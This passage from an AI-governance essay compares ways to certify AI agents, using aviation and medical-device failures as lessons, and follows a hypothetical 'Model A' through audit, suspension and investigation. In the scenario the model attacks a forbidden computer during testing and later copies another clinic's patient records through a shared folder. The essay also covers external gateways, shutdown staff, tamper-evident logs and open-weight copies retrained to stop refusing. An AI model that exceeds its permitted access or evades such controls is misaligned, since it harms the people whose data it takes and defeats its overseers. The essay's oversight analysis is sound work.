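| Licensed private certifiers | Can pay more and specialise | Fast if there are enough of them | Fear of losing clients | Developers may choose the most lenient |
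| Industry body | Best knowledge of the models | Fast on technical matters, probably slow to punish a member | Members write the rules for themselves | Usually none |

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility needed. The FAA's record gives some support to that doubt, but it also shows that public ownership doesn't prevent capture. The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey, 49 per cent of the FAA employees who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

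Private certification has failed too. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a licensed private certifier, approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced all its visits in advance. Competition between certifiers could make such failures more likely, as it did with credit ratings before 2008. If one certifier refused Model A, its developer could look for a more lenient one. A rule requiring the second certifier to read the first one's file and explain any different decision would make this harder.

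An industry body is the weakest choice to issue certificates, because the developers that fund it would have to agree to punish one another. It could still help develop testing methods. Boeing developed the 737 MAX's systems using guidelines from SAE International, an engineering association, and FAA guidance accepts those guidelines. Developers could similarly contribute tests while someone else decides whether a model passes.

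A state agency should probably issue, suspend and withdraw certificates, with licensed private auditors doing most of the examination. The agency would assign the auditors, so they could compete on the quality of their work rather than on pleasing developers. The agency would need enough engineers of its own to challenge the auditors, and a separate body would need to inspect them, as the PCAOB inspects financial auditors. More than one country should keep the power to suspend certificates. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, without needing its agreement.

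### Model A from certificate to suspension

Suppose such an agency receives the audit report on version 2.1 of Model A. It can't issue a certificate because the auditor found that the model attacked a forbidden computer, which is a blocking finding. The developer retrains the model as version 2.2, and the auditor finds no such attack in 300 new simulated jobs.

If the auditor sees no attacks in 300 runs, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At 1,000 jobs a month, that would be 120 attacks a year, and the certifier's rule allows only one. To show by testing alone that the model met the rule, the auditor would need about 36,000 runs without an attack.

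The developer therefore adds a gateway, ordinary software outside the model that blocks connections to any computer not on the customer's list. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended the same principle for aircraft, removing hazards through design instead of relying on the pilot to react correctly. The auditor can inspect the gateway's code and attack it directly, which is much easier than predicting the model's behaviour. The agency issues a certificate for version 2.2 on the condition that the gateway stays on.

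Ten weeks later the developer wants to let the model open files in customers' cloud storage, and calls this an update to its existing file tool. The agency's engineers disagree, because cloud storage can contain folders shared by other organisations, and the gateway checks computers but not folders. They bar the new tool from security jobs until the auditor has tested it, but allow it for office work, which seems less risky. In June a clinic reports that Model A opened another clinic's shared folder and copied patient records while preparing invoices.

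| Event | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate issued | The agency's certification board | Audit report, new tests and attacks on the gateway | Within 30 days of the final report |
| New tool proposed | The agency's engineers, who classify the change | The developer's description, the code and the list of conditions | Five working days, with no release before then |
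| Incident reported | The developer must report it; the clinic may do so directly | Any credible sign of serious harm | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Certificate suspended for cloud storage | The agency's duty officer | The clinic's logs, or one successful repetition of the fault | Within 24 hours of the report |
| Cause investigated | An independent investigation board | Logs, the model version, change records and interviews | First findings in ten days, full report in 60 |
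| Certificate restored or withdrawn | The certification board | The investigation, and the auditor's tests of the repair | Within ten days of the tests |

The duty officer should need only credible evidence of danger to suspend a tool, since a mistaken suspension does far less harm than a second incident. The developer could appeal, but the suspension would stand during the appeal. Customers could go on using version 2.2 without cloud storage, and a public register would list what remained certified. If an agent were spreading between computers, even 24 hours would be too long, so the certificate should require the developer to keep staff on duty with the authority to shut the model down.

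The agency shouldn't investigate the cause itself, because its engineers mistakenly allowed the tool for office work. The auditor might also have missed something. METR and Redwood Research, which were independent of OpenAI, relied on it for access when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. An investigation board would need the legal power to have the records preserved and then to obtain them. After the Ethiopian crash, a whistleblower alleged that airline staff had opened the aircraft's maintenance records the next day, when they should have been sealed. A developer can alter logs far more easily than an airline can alter paper, so it should send hashes of its logs to the board within hours.

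If the board finds an honest mistake, the agency can restore the certificate once the auditor has tested a repair. If it finds that the developer knew about the fault and described the tool misleadingly, the agency should withdraw the certificate and review everything else that relied on the developer's word. But while certification remains voluntary, the developer could keep selling the suspended feature unless a law, or the terms of customers' contracts or insurance policies, prevented it.

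### Copies that nobody can recall

Suppose the developer had also published version 2.2 as open weights, so anyone could download the parameters. The agency could suspend the certificate, but nobody could switch off the downloaded copies. They run without the developer's gateway, and their owners can train them to stop refusing requests.

The agency could still limit the damage by listing the hashes of the affected files, asking hosting sites to remove the files or attach a warning, and ordering cloud companies within its jurisdiction to stop offering the model. It could also tell hospitals that run their own copies how to block shared folders. These measures would mostly help careful users. A criminal would ignore the warning, and the list would miss converted copies, since even a harmless conversion to a smaller file changes the hash.

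The certifier therefore has to make the important decision before the developer publishes the model's parameters. The auditor should test the model with every safeguard removed and after extra training by a skilled attacker, because somebody will eventually try both. If the developer first offered the model as a hosted service for a few months, the certifier would have some record of how it performed in use while the developer could still withdraw it. If the unprotected version gave serious help with biological weapons, the certifier should refuse to certify the model for open release, however good the filters on the hosted product were.

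For a less dangerous model, the certificate could cover the published file and the results of those tests, but it shouldn't cover what people build with the file. A hospital that runs its own copy would need a separate check of its tools, filters and permissions, much as each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.
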